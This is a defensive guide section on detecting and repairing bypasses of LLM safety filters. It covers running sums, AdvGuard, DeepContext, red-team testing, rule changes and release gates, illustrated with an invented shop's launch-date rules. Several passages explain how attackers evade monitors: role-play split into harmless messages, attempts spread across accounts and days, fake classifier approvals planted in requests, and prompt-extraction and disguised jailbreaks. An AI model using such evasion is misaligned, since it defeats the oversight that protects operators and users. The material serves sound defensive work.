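An attacker who triggers one rule a day will never reach five in a day. A running sum, which statisticians call CUSUM (cumulative sum), can detect this kind of small but persistent excess:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of matches on day t, and k is an allowance between the normal rate and the rate the monitor should detect. This k is unrelated to the dispersion. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum reaches a limit h. Quiet days lower the sum, but never below zero, so an attacker can't use a month of good behaviour to offset later matches.

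Suppose the allowance k is 0.6, the alarm threshold h is 5, and an account has 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 2 matches on ten successive days. The cumulative sum reaches 5 on the tenth day, although no single day had more than two matches. An innocent customer who averages one match a day would trigger the same alarm, so the allowance has to reflect what is normal for that kind of account.

The same method can detect a falling match rate if the monitor adds k − xₜ instead. Take a rule that normally matches 40 requests a day. With an allowance k of 35, the sum grows by about 5 a day if the average drops to 30, so it reaches a limit of 30 after about six days. If the rule stops matching anything, the sum reaches 35 on the first day and triggers the alarm.

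A running sum can also track a harmfulness score from message to message within a conversation. In theory, this method has the shortest possible worst-case delay in detecting a change, for a given rate of false alarms. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds only if the score tends to rise during an attack and doesn't rise in harmless conversation. The study tested the method on 6,000 conversations, 2,526 of which ended in a successful jailbreak. It raised an alarm in 12.1% of the successful attacks and 15.1% of the other conversations, so conversations with an alarm were slightly less likely to end in a successful jailbreak than those without one.

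The study explains this with role-play attacks, in which each message is polite and only the story the messages build together is harmful. Each message scores nearly zero, so a monitor that adds up the scores gets a total of nearly zero, however long the conversation lasts. The questions about whether the lamp is new, is cordless and will arrive before Easter would pass such a monitor for the same reason.

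### AdvGuard: looking for related requests

Other monitors look at how requests relate to each other. AdvGuard, described by Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, is meant to stop people from extracting a model's hidden instructions through repeated questions. It works as follows:

1. A classifier scores each request by itself, and AdvGuard blocks those that score above 0.8.
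2. AdvGuard computes an embedding of each remaining request and links the request to the most similar earlier one in the session, provided the two are similar enough. To set the cutoff for similarity, it uses 10,000 harmless requests.
3. Linked requests form groups. For each group, AdvGuard adds up the similarities along the links, so a long series of close rewordings gets a high total.
4. Once a group contains 30 requests, a statistical test checks whether its total is unusually high compared with the other groups.
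5. If it is, a neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether the group looks like an attack or like ordinary repeated work, such as editing a text. If the network finds an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard on requests from four published attack methods, mixed with nine times as many harmless requests. It detected 91% to 100% of the attacking requests and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. Its advantage over filters that read each request separately was largest against LeakAgent, an automated attacker trained by trial and error. AdvGuard caught at least 94% of LeakAgent's requests, while PromptGuard caught about 35% and LLM Guard about 71%. When the harmless requests came from real multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard caught every attack and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of requests.

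They also put AdvGuard between two automated attackers and four fairly small models. The attackers reproduced the instructions exactly in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. The attackers could learn from refusals but were not designed to avoid forming groups of similar requests. Nayan and colleagues argue that avoiding this would require many more requests, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

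Most of the improvement came from grouping similar requests. In tests on three sets of conversations, the classifier for single requests caught 69% of attacks, and adding the groups and the statistical test raised this to 100%. The neural network reduced false positives, from 6.7% to 3.2% on the most varied set. The shop could therefore get much of the benefit by just counting close rewordings, if it can tolerate more false alarms.

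The minimum of 30 related requests is a serious limitation. The shop's automated attacker once got the launch date after 12 attempts and once after 34. Even if AdvGuard had put all the attempts in one group, its later stages could not have prevented the leak after 12. Past the minimum, AdvGuard checks a group only every ten requests, so it might also have been too late to prevent the leak after 34. It also clears its record of links at regular intervals. If it does this once a day, an attacker who sends 25 related requests each day has to get past only the single-request classifier.

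### DeepContext: remembering the conversation

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a monitor that keeps a summary of the conversation in the form of 2,048 numbers. After each message, a small neural network updates the summary:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

Here hₜ₋₁ is the old summary, h̃ₜ is a proposed new one based partly on the latest message, and ⊙ denotes multiplication number by number. The network computes zₜ, which lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of each number to replace. A classifier then reads the summary and the latest message, so it can also catch a blatant attack in the first message.

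Albrethsen and colleagues trained DeepContext on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious, and tested it on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations. It detected 83% of the attacks, after an average of 4.24 messages, and 86% of the conversations it flagged were attacks. The next-best detector tested caught 61%. They do not report a false alarm rate, but their figures imply that DeepContext flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations.

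The share of alarms that were real is high because a fifth of the test conversations were attacks. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, about 2% of the alarms would be real. The test may also have been easier than normal use. The median attack had seven messages and the median harmless conversation had four, so length alone helped distinguish them. Some test conversations came from the same collections as the training data, though the examples were different. Albrethsen and colleagues work for the security company Highflame and tested their own system, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

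In one of their comparisons, four language models used as judges did no better with the whole conversation than with only the last five messages, and three did worse. Giving a judge more history can make suspicious messages harder to spot among harmless ones.

### Measuring time to detect

Time to detect is the number of requests an attacker makes before monitoring raises an alarm. An average can be misleading because it usually leaves out attacks that the monitor never detected. In the test of DeepContext, Qwen3Guard had the shortest average, 3.12 messages, but caught only 36% of attacks. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that it detected mainly the obvious ones. Nayan and colleagues use the term for both the number of requests before AdvGuard acts and the ten-request interval between its checks, so their figure of 10 is not comparable with the others.

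The shop should compare time to detect with the attempt that first succeeded, which it can do by replaying its logs of earlier attacks through the monitor. Suppose it replays the four sessions in which its automated attacker got the launch date, with a block threshold of 3. The times to detect are invented.

| First bypass | Third flagged request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt 12 | Attempt 7 | Stopped in time |
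| Attempt 34 | Attempt 5 | Stopped in time |
| Attempt 58 | Attempt 61 | Detected too late |
| Attempt 96 | Never | Missed |

The monitor detected three of the four attacks but prevented only two. A late alarm is still useful because the shop learns that the date has leaked and can bring the announcement forward. The median summarizes the detection times better than the average because it can include the missed attack as a very long time. Here the median is 34, halfway between the two middle times, 7 and 61.

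### Attacking the monitor

The attackers in a replay didn't know about the monitor, so the shop also needs testers who do. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of a monitor that compares activity across sessions and accounts. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could start again with an empty record at any time, which let them try many approaches without earlier attempts counting against them.

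A monitor that uses a language model to read suspicious sessions can be vulnerable to the same attacks as the model it protects. Some testers wrote fake classifier results and fake approvals into their requests so that the monitor would treat the requests as already cleared. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a harmful task into steps within one conversation, but with so few sessions the true miss rate could be as high as 10%.

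Attackers tended to reuse variants of the same attack, even after switching to a new user ID. The monitor therefore flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as it built up within one conversation. The increase across sessions occurred even though the monitor was designed for attacks split over several accounts rather than repeated jailbreak attempts.

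The shop's testers can try the same tactics on a smaller scale. One tester could spread 100 attempts over 25 accounts, another could make three attempts a day for a month, and a third could put an innocent question about lampshades between every two attacks. For each tactic, the shop records whether the alarm came before the bypass and how much longer the attack took. If spreading the attack over 25 accounts defeats the monitor but takes a week, the monitor is still useful against anyone unwilling to spend that long.

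Testers should also act like difficult but innocent customers. They could rephrase a refused question four times, share an account with a colleague, or ask about garden herons all afternoon. If the staff on duty don't know about the test, it also shows how quickly they respond to an alarm.

An attacker might also use the monitor against other people. If someone puts the word "Heron" in a popular product review, the assistant will retrieve that review in many customers' sessions, and the rule will match each time. With a block threshold of 3, the filter could end the sessions of customers who have done nothing wrong. The shop should therefore count towards the threshold only matches in text the customer wrote, and log matches in retrieved text under the page they came from.

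### Attacks that leave no trail

Monitoring rule matches over time can detect attackers whose failed attempts are visible to the system's owner. An attack planted in a document may need only one try, and it appears in the session of a victim with a clean history. The attacker may never have opened an account. Nayan and colleagues exclude such attacks from AdvGuard's scope, along with attacks coordinated across several accounts. Grouping matches by document instead of by account helps when the same text appears in several sessions, but not the first time it appears.

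If the shop uses a classifier that anyone can download, an attacker can also test wordings on their own copy and send the shop only one that passes. The shop's own deny rules are harder to test against because the attacker doesn't have the list. This is a good reason to combine a public classifier with private rules, and to treat a leak of the rules as an incident in itself.

Normal use changes too. In December the shop has many new customers, most of whom ask about dates because they want their parcels before Christmas. A baseline from September would raise alarms about all of them. If the monitor keeps updating its baseline, it will adjust to the Christmas traffic, but a patient attacker can also shift the baseline by slowly increasing their number of matches. To limit this, the shop can also keep a fixed baseline from a period it has checked by hand, and investigate any account that looks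 abnormal against one baseline but not the other.

### Sommer and Paxson's objections

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised more general doubts in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why operators hardly used anomaly detection against network intrusions, despite many years of research. They argued that machine learning is better at finding more of what it has already seen than at recognising something new and hostile. They also said that errors in this field have serious consequences, good training data are scarce, normal traffic varies enormously, and detectors are hard to evaluate soundly. An operator can see from a detector's output that something is unusual, but not what it means. Sommer and Paxson urged researchers to concentrate on a specific threat and understand why their detectors work, rather than give up on the method.

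Monitoring rule matches avoids some of these problems. The shop's staff can work out where to look from an alarm such as "four different rules in ten minutes, then a similar request that passed", because people wrote the rules for stated reasons. The response to an alarm can be as mild as a slower check, so false alarms do less harm. AdvGuard is limited to one threat, as Sommer and Paxson recommended, and it learns from examples of attacks instead of treating everything unusual as hostile. To see whether it could also detect new kinds of attack, Nayan and colleagues left each attack method out of the training in turn and tested AdvGuard on the missing one. It detected at least 99.9% of the attacks each time.

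Pfister and colleagues constructed their legitimate sessions, Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks into unrelated collections of harmless requests, and Albrethsen and colleagues assembled their test from ten public datasets. None of these tests measured false alarms over months of one company's real traffic. The shop won't know how many of its own customers the monitor would stop until it has run the monitor on them in shadow mode.

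### Privacy

To link requests over time, the shop has to keep records about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Pfister and colleagues never asked players of the game Gandalf about themselves, but when they searched the prompts before publishing them, they found 33 containing an e-mail address, a phone number or an IP address. They did not search for names, because they couldn't distinguish real people from invented ones. The shop's chats will contain far more personal data, since customers routinely type in their addresses and order numbers.

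David C's advice to consider logging full inputs and outputs therefore conflicts with the principle of keeping as little personal data as possible. The shop can reduce the conflict by storing different data for different lengths of time. Counting matches requires only an account number, a time and a rule vector. Finding rewordings requires embeddings, which the shop should protect like the messages because they can reveal a lot about the text. The shop might keep the full text for a few days, and longer only for sessions that raised an alarm.

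Linking several accounts to one person is more intrusive, because it may involve comparing devices, network addresses or payment cards. It can also link unrelated people, since everyone in a school or office may share one network address. Keeping a lamp's launch date secret hardly justifies such measures, though preventing a system from giving dangerous advice might. The shop should tell customers that it monitors use of the assistant for abuse, limit who can read the records, and give anyone it blocks a way to reach a person who can lift the block.

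## Changing the rules after a finding

When testing or monitoring reveals a bypass, adding the offending sentence to the deny list is the quickest repair but usually the worst. Although it blocks the attack in the report, the next customer will word the question differently.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much five defences could learn from one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They then attacked with more jailbreaks of the same kinds and with altered versions, such as requests in Morse code where the example had used a simpler cipher. One defence used regular expressions that a language model wrote to match the attacks, and another used a retrained input classifier. Both cut the success rate of same-kind attacks more than 15-fold. The regular expressions did clearly worse on the altered versions, while the retrained classifier still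 cut their success rate about 15-fold.

These regular expressions were already much broader than a single sentence. For each kind of jailbreak, a language model had tried 1,000 times to imitate the example, and the defences also learned from these imitations. Without the imitations, the retrained classifier would have let through about 12% of attacks instead of 1.3%. The attackers in this test did not study the new defences, so the results probably overstate how well the defences work.

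Blocking the exact sentence is still a useful stopgap when an attack is circulating online and people paste it in unchanged. The shop should give such an entry an expiry date so that it doesn't stay on the list for years.

### Choosing where to make the repair

The shop should first check whether removing an ability or a permission would make the harmful result impossible. Keeping the lamp's description out of the assistant's instructions does this without blocking innocent questions, but the assistant then can't do anything that needs the description.

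Telling the model not to do something doesn't remove its ability to do it. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public files in which developers give Claude Code standing instructions. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how closely the control had to match. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" because that instruction names a command. To enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", the developer would have to add a scanner, because no built-in control reads what the agent is about to commit. A language model classified about half of the security rules as checkable by added code, though nobody verified that part of its classification.

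If the shop can't remove the ability, it should check whether canonicalisation would help. When a bypass differs from a blocked request only in how the text is written, repairing the canonicaliser fixes every rule at once. Changing what the filter reads can also stop many bypasses at once. Attackers beat Anthropic's first classifiers by scattering a question through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles that looked harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues had one classifier read the reply together with the question instead of listing the disguises. This at first took about 50% more computing.

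The remaining bypasses are in plain language that the filter read correctly and let through. A broader rule suits those that share words legitimate customers seldom combine, while retraining the classifier is better for those that share only their meaning. Some requests, such as "Is anything new coming in spring?", look exactly like innocent ones. Blocking them would make the assistant useless, so they belong in the monitoring, where a match alone doesn't block anyone.

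### One change to the Heron rules

In this invented case, a tester got the launch date by asking the assistant when the new lamp goes on sale. The question is in ordinary English, so there is nothing to canonicalise. The shop can't remove the description in time because the agency that runs the assistant needs three weeks to change its instructions.

A colleague writes 40 variants of the question, shows 20 to the rule's author and holds back the rest. The author then writes a broader rule that matches any word for a lamp near a phrase about going on sale. The shop compares this rule with two alternatives.

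| Change | Held-out variants caught | Borderline requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the exact sentence | 1 of 20 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Broader rule | 18 of 20 | 6 of 60 | 2 of 1,000 |
| Broader rule sends matches to a retrained classifier | 17 of 20 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 1,000 |

The six borderline requests come from people asking when a sold-out lamp will be back or when the winter sale on lamps begins. The 10% rate applies only to customers like them. To estimate the total number of wrong blocks, the shop needs the ordinary rate of 0.2%. At 2,000 requests a day, that is about four wrong blocks a day, but the rate is based on only two wrong blocks in 1,000 requests, so the true number could be anywhere from one to 15.

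Blocking is worthwhile if

N × f × c < a × d × h

where N is the number of legitimate requests a day, f the false positive rate, c the cost of a wrong block, a the number of attacks a day that would otherwise succeed, d the share of them that the rule stops, and h the harm of one success. If a wrong block costs €2 in staff time and lost sales, the left side is €8 a day. If one outsider every 50 days would otherwise get the date this way, the rule prevents 0.018 leaks a day. It therefore pays for itself if a leak costs more than about €440, which a spoiled product launch surely does.

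A retailer with a million requests a day would wrongly block 2,000 of them. If it faced no more attacks than the shop, a leak would have to cost more than €220,000 to justify the rule. If attacks grow in proportion to traffic, both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor, so size makes no difference. The retailer would probably do better with the option in the last row of the table, where the rule is only used to select requests for a closer look. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system could likewise send about 10% of traffic to the second, because requests sent there weren't automatically refused.

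Peng and colleagues point out that repairing a filter after each finding works when a single failure does little damage. When one reply could help someone make a weapon, the filter's first miss may already be a disaster, so the owner has to accept more false positives or remove the ability.

### Trying a rule in shadow mode

A thousand old requests are too few to show what a rule will do to live traffic, so the shop can first run it in shadow mode. For this purpose, OWASP CRS lets the operator set two levels of strictness. The executing level determines which rules run, and the blocking level determines which of them count towards the score that blocks a request. To move from level 1 to level 2, an operator does the following:

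1. Raise the executing level to 2 and leave the blocking level at 1.
2. Read the new matches and write exceptions for the false positives.
3. Raise the blocking level to 2 when few false positives remain.

OWASP CRS advises against raising the score threshold during the change instead, since that would let through attacks the site used to block.

Two weeks in shadow mode would give the shop 28,000 requests and, at the expected rate, 56 matches. One person could read those in an hour and identify the customers whose legitimate requests the rule would block. The 95% interval for the match rate would narrow to between 0.15% and 0.26%.

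The bypass stays open during those two weeks. For a serious finding, the shop should block first and correct the false positives afterwards. Shadow mode also can't show how people react to a refusal. Refused customers often rephrase and trigger the rule again, so the number of matches may rise when blocking starts.

Christian Folini, writing for OWASP CRS, advises against treating visitors from abroad as suspicious and applying stricter rules only to them. Operators who regard those visitors as likely attackers won't bother to remove the false positives, and a local customer who goes on holiday will then run into all of them. If the operators did remove the false positives, they could apply the stricter rules to everybody.

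### Working through thousands of false alarms

A new rule set can produce so many false alarms that nobody knows where to begin. netnea's tutorial *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* sets out a procedure and tests it on a deliberately difficult case, a test website with articles about SQL injection. With the Core Rule Set (CRS) at its strictest level, 10,000 harmless requests to read and search the articles set off more than 28,000 alarms.

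netnea starts with a threshold of 10,000 points, so high that the firewall blocks nobody. With a strict threshold on the first day, the firewall may block the wrong customer, who phones a manager, who has it switched off. In many installations the author had seen, that was the end of the project. This doesn't contradict OWASP CRS's warning about raising thresholds, because a site with no firewall has no protection to lose.

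The operator then deals with the highest-scoring harmless requests first, because lowering the threshold below their scores would block them. In the test, seven harmless requests scored 144 or 171, so a threshold of 100 would have blocked them. Five rules produced these scores. netnea removed some of these rules and stopped applying others to a particular field or page, then ran the 10,000 requests again.

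| Rounds completed | Highest score | Requests with no alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 171 | 50% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 60 | 86% | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 95% | 50 |
| 3 | 5 | 96% | 10 |
| 4 | None | 100% | 5 (the target) |

The first round cut the average score from 12.6 to 1.6. A request with a very high score usually triggers the same rules as many requests with lower scores, so adjusting the rules for seven requests lowered the scores of thousands. An operator could also start with the rules that match most often. netnea expects either order to lead to the same final settings, but finds that people are less likely to give up if they start with the highest-scoring requests.

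netnea measured the final zero on the same requests that had guided the exceptions, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Some exceptions also removed real protection. The site's search form no longer had any SQL injection rules, and netnea trusted the website's software to handle such attacks. The shop should rerun its attacks after each round and, where possible, limit each exception to a specific place. An exception for the product search box is safer than one for messages containing "pond", because attackers can add that word too.

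Some alarms in real traffic are genuine. The tutorial's author once showed a workshop how to remove a supposed false alarm and later learned that it had been a real attack. A second person should therefore read the request before anyone writes an exception for it.

### Release gates

A release gate is a set of tests that a change must pass before it goes live. Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, in a talk announced as SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, describes a classifier that his team retrains on verified misses and on legitimate prompts it wrongly blocked. A new version ships only if it still catches enough attacks and its false positives stay within a budget. The shop's gate could have four parts:

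1. The rule loads without an error and matches the request that prompted it.
2. The finding and the 20 variants the author saw join the regression suite, the fixed suite that the shop reruns after every change. The filter must still block everything in the suite that it blocked before.
3. The filter catches at least 16 of the 20 held-out variants.
4. Wrong blocks stay within the budgets for ordinary and borderline requests.

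The first part matters because people deploy rules with typing errors. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), which generates rules for the network monitor Suricata, reports separately how many of its rules load and how many match the traffic they came from. It also counts how many recordings of harmless traffic triggered at least one alert.

The third part is a weak test with so few variants. A rule that catches 90% of such questions would pass about 96% of the time, but one that catches only 70% would pass about 24% of the time. Using more variants would better distinguish the two rules. The colleague should tell the author only how many variants the rule missed, so that the variants stay hidden.

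The budget should cover the whole filter. If the shop allowed each new rule to block 0.2% of ordinary requests, ten rules together could block nearly 2%. Borderline requests need their own budget. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in a much harder science test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of security, so a team that exceeds its borderline budget may be able to fix this with more computing power.

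### When the model or the attackers change

The shop should also retest after every model update, because a more capable main model can turn an old miss into a bypass. In Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, Nancy Wang of the software company 1Password says the attack suite should run automatically after model updates, prompt changes and new agent settings. The suite should include the misses that the old model failed to answer.

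Attackers also change their methods while the system stays the same. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on a month of data from early 2023 and tested it on the rest of the year. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months. Retraining it every week on labels it generated itself, with no new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

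Self-training works only if attacks change gradually. If the detector mistakes an entirely new attack for a legitimate request, retraining reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who did might deliberately feed it misleading examples. They therefore added a separate monitor that takes the wrapping from a suspicious prompt, puts other forbidden questions in it and checks whether the model answers them. The monitor missed more attacks overall than the retrained detector but caught some new kinds that the detector didn't. The shop could do the same in a test copy of the assistant, by putting a question about Heron in the wrapping.

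Each rule change also makes the monitoring baselines out of date. If the lamp rule used to match 40 requests a day and the broader version matches 55, a running sum with an allowance of 45 and a limit of 30 raises an alarm on the third day, even though customers are behaving as before. If the shop deletes most messages after a few days, it can't recalculate the old baseline, so it should take the new one from the shadow-mode counts. Until it has enough counts, it should keep the old rule running in the background and base the alarms on that rule's matches. The shop must log the rule's version with every match to be able to separate the two periods later.

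*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested alarms for changes in traffic on four safety classifiers. The alarms detected 91.5% of the changes but also went off in 5.6% of comparison runs where nothing had changed. Because an alarm can be false, someone should read a sample of requests before anyone resets a baseline or retrains anything.

### Retiring rules

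Rule lists grow because adding a rule feels safer than deleting one. But each old rule can still block innocent customers, and a long list is harder to audit. Every few months, the shop can count how many attacks in the regression suite and the live log were caught by each rule alone. A rule that caught no attacks on its own is a candidate for removal. netnea used similar reasoning when it dropped a rule that matched more than two special characters, since a milder version of the rule remained.

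The shop should retire rules one at a time and repeat the count after each. Two rules that catch the same attacks both have a count of zero, but deleting both would let those attacks through. Before deleting a rule, the shop can put it back into shadow mode for a month to see whether it matches any attack that the rest of the filter misses. The rule's test cases stay in the regression suite so that the shop will notice if a later change lets those attacks through.

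Some rules need a removal date from the start. When the Heron lamp goes on sale, customers will ask for it by name, and the shop will want the assistant to answer them. If the deny rules are still in place, the filter will block people who want to buy the lamp.
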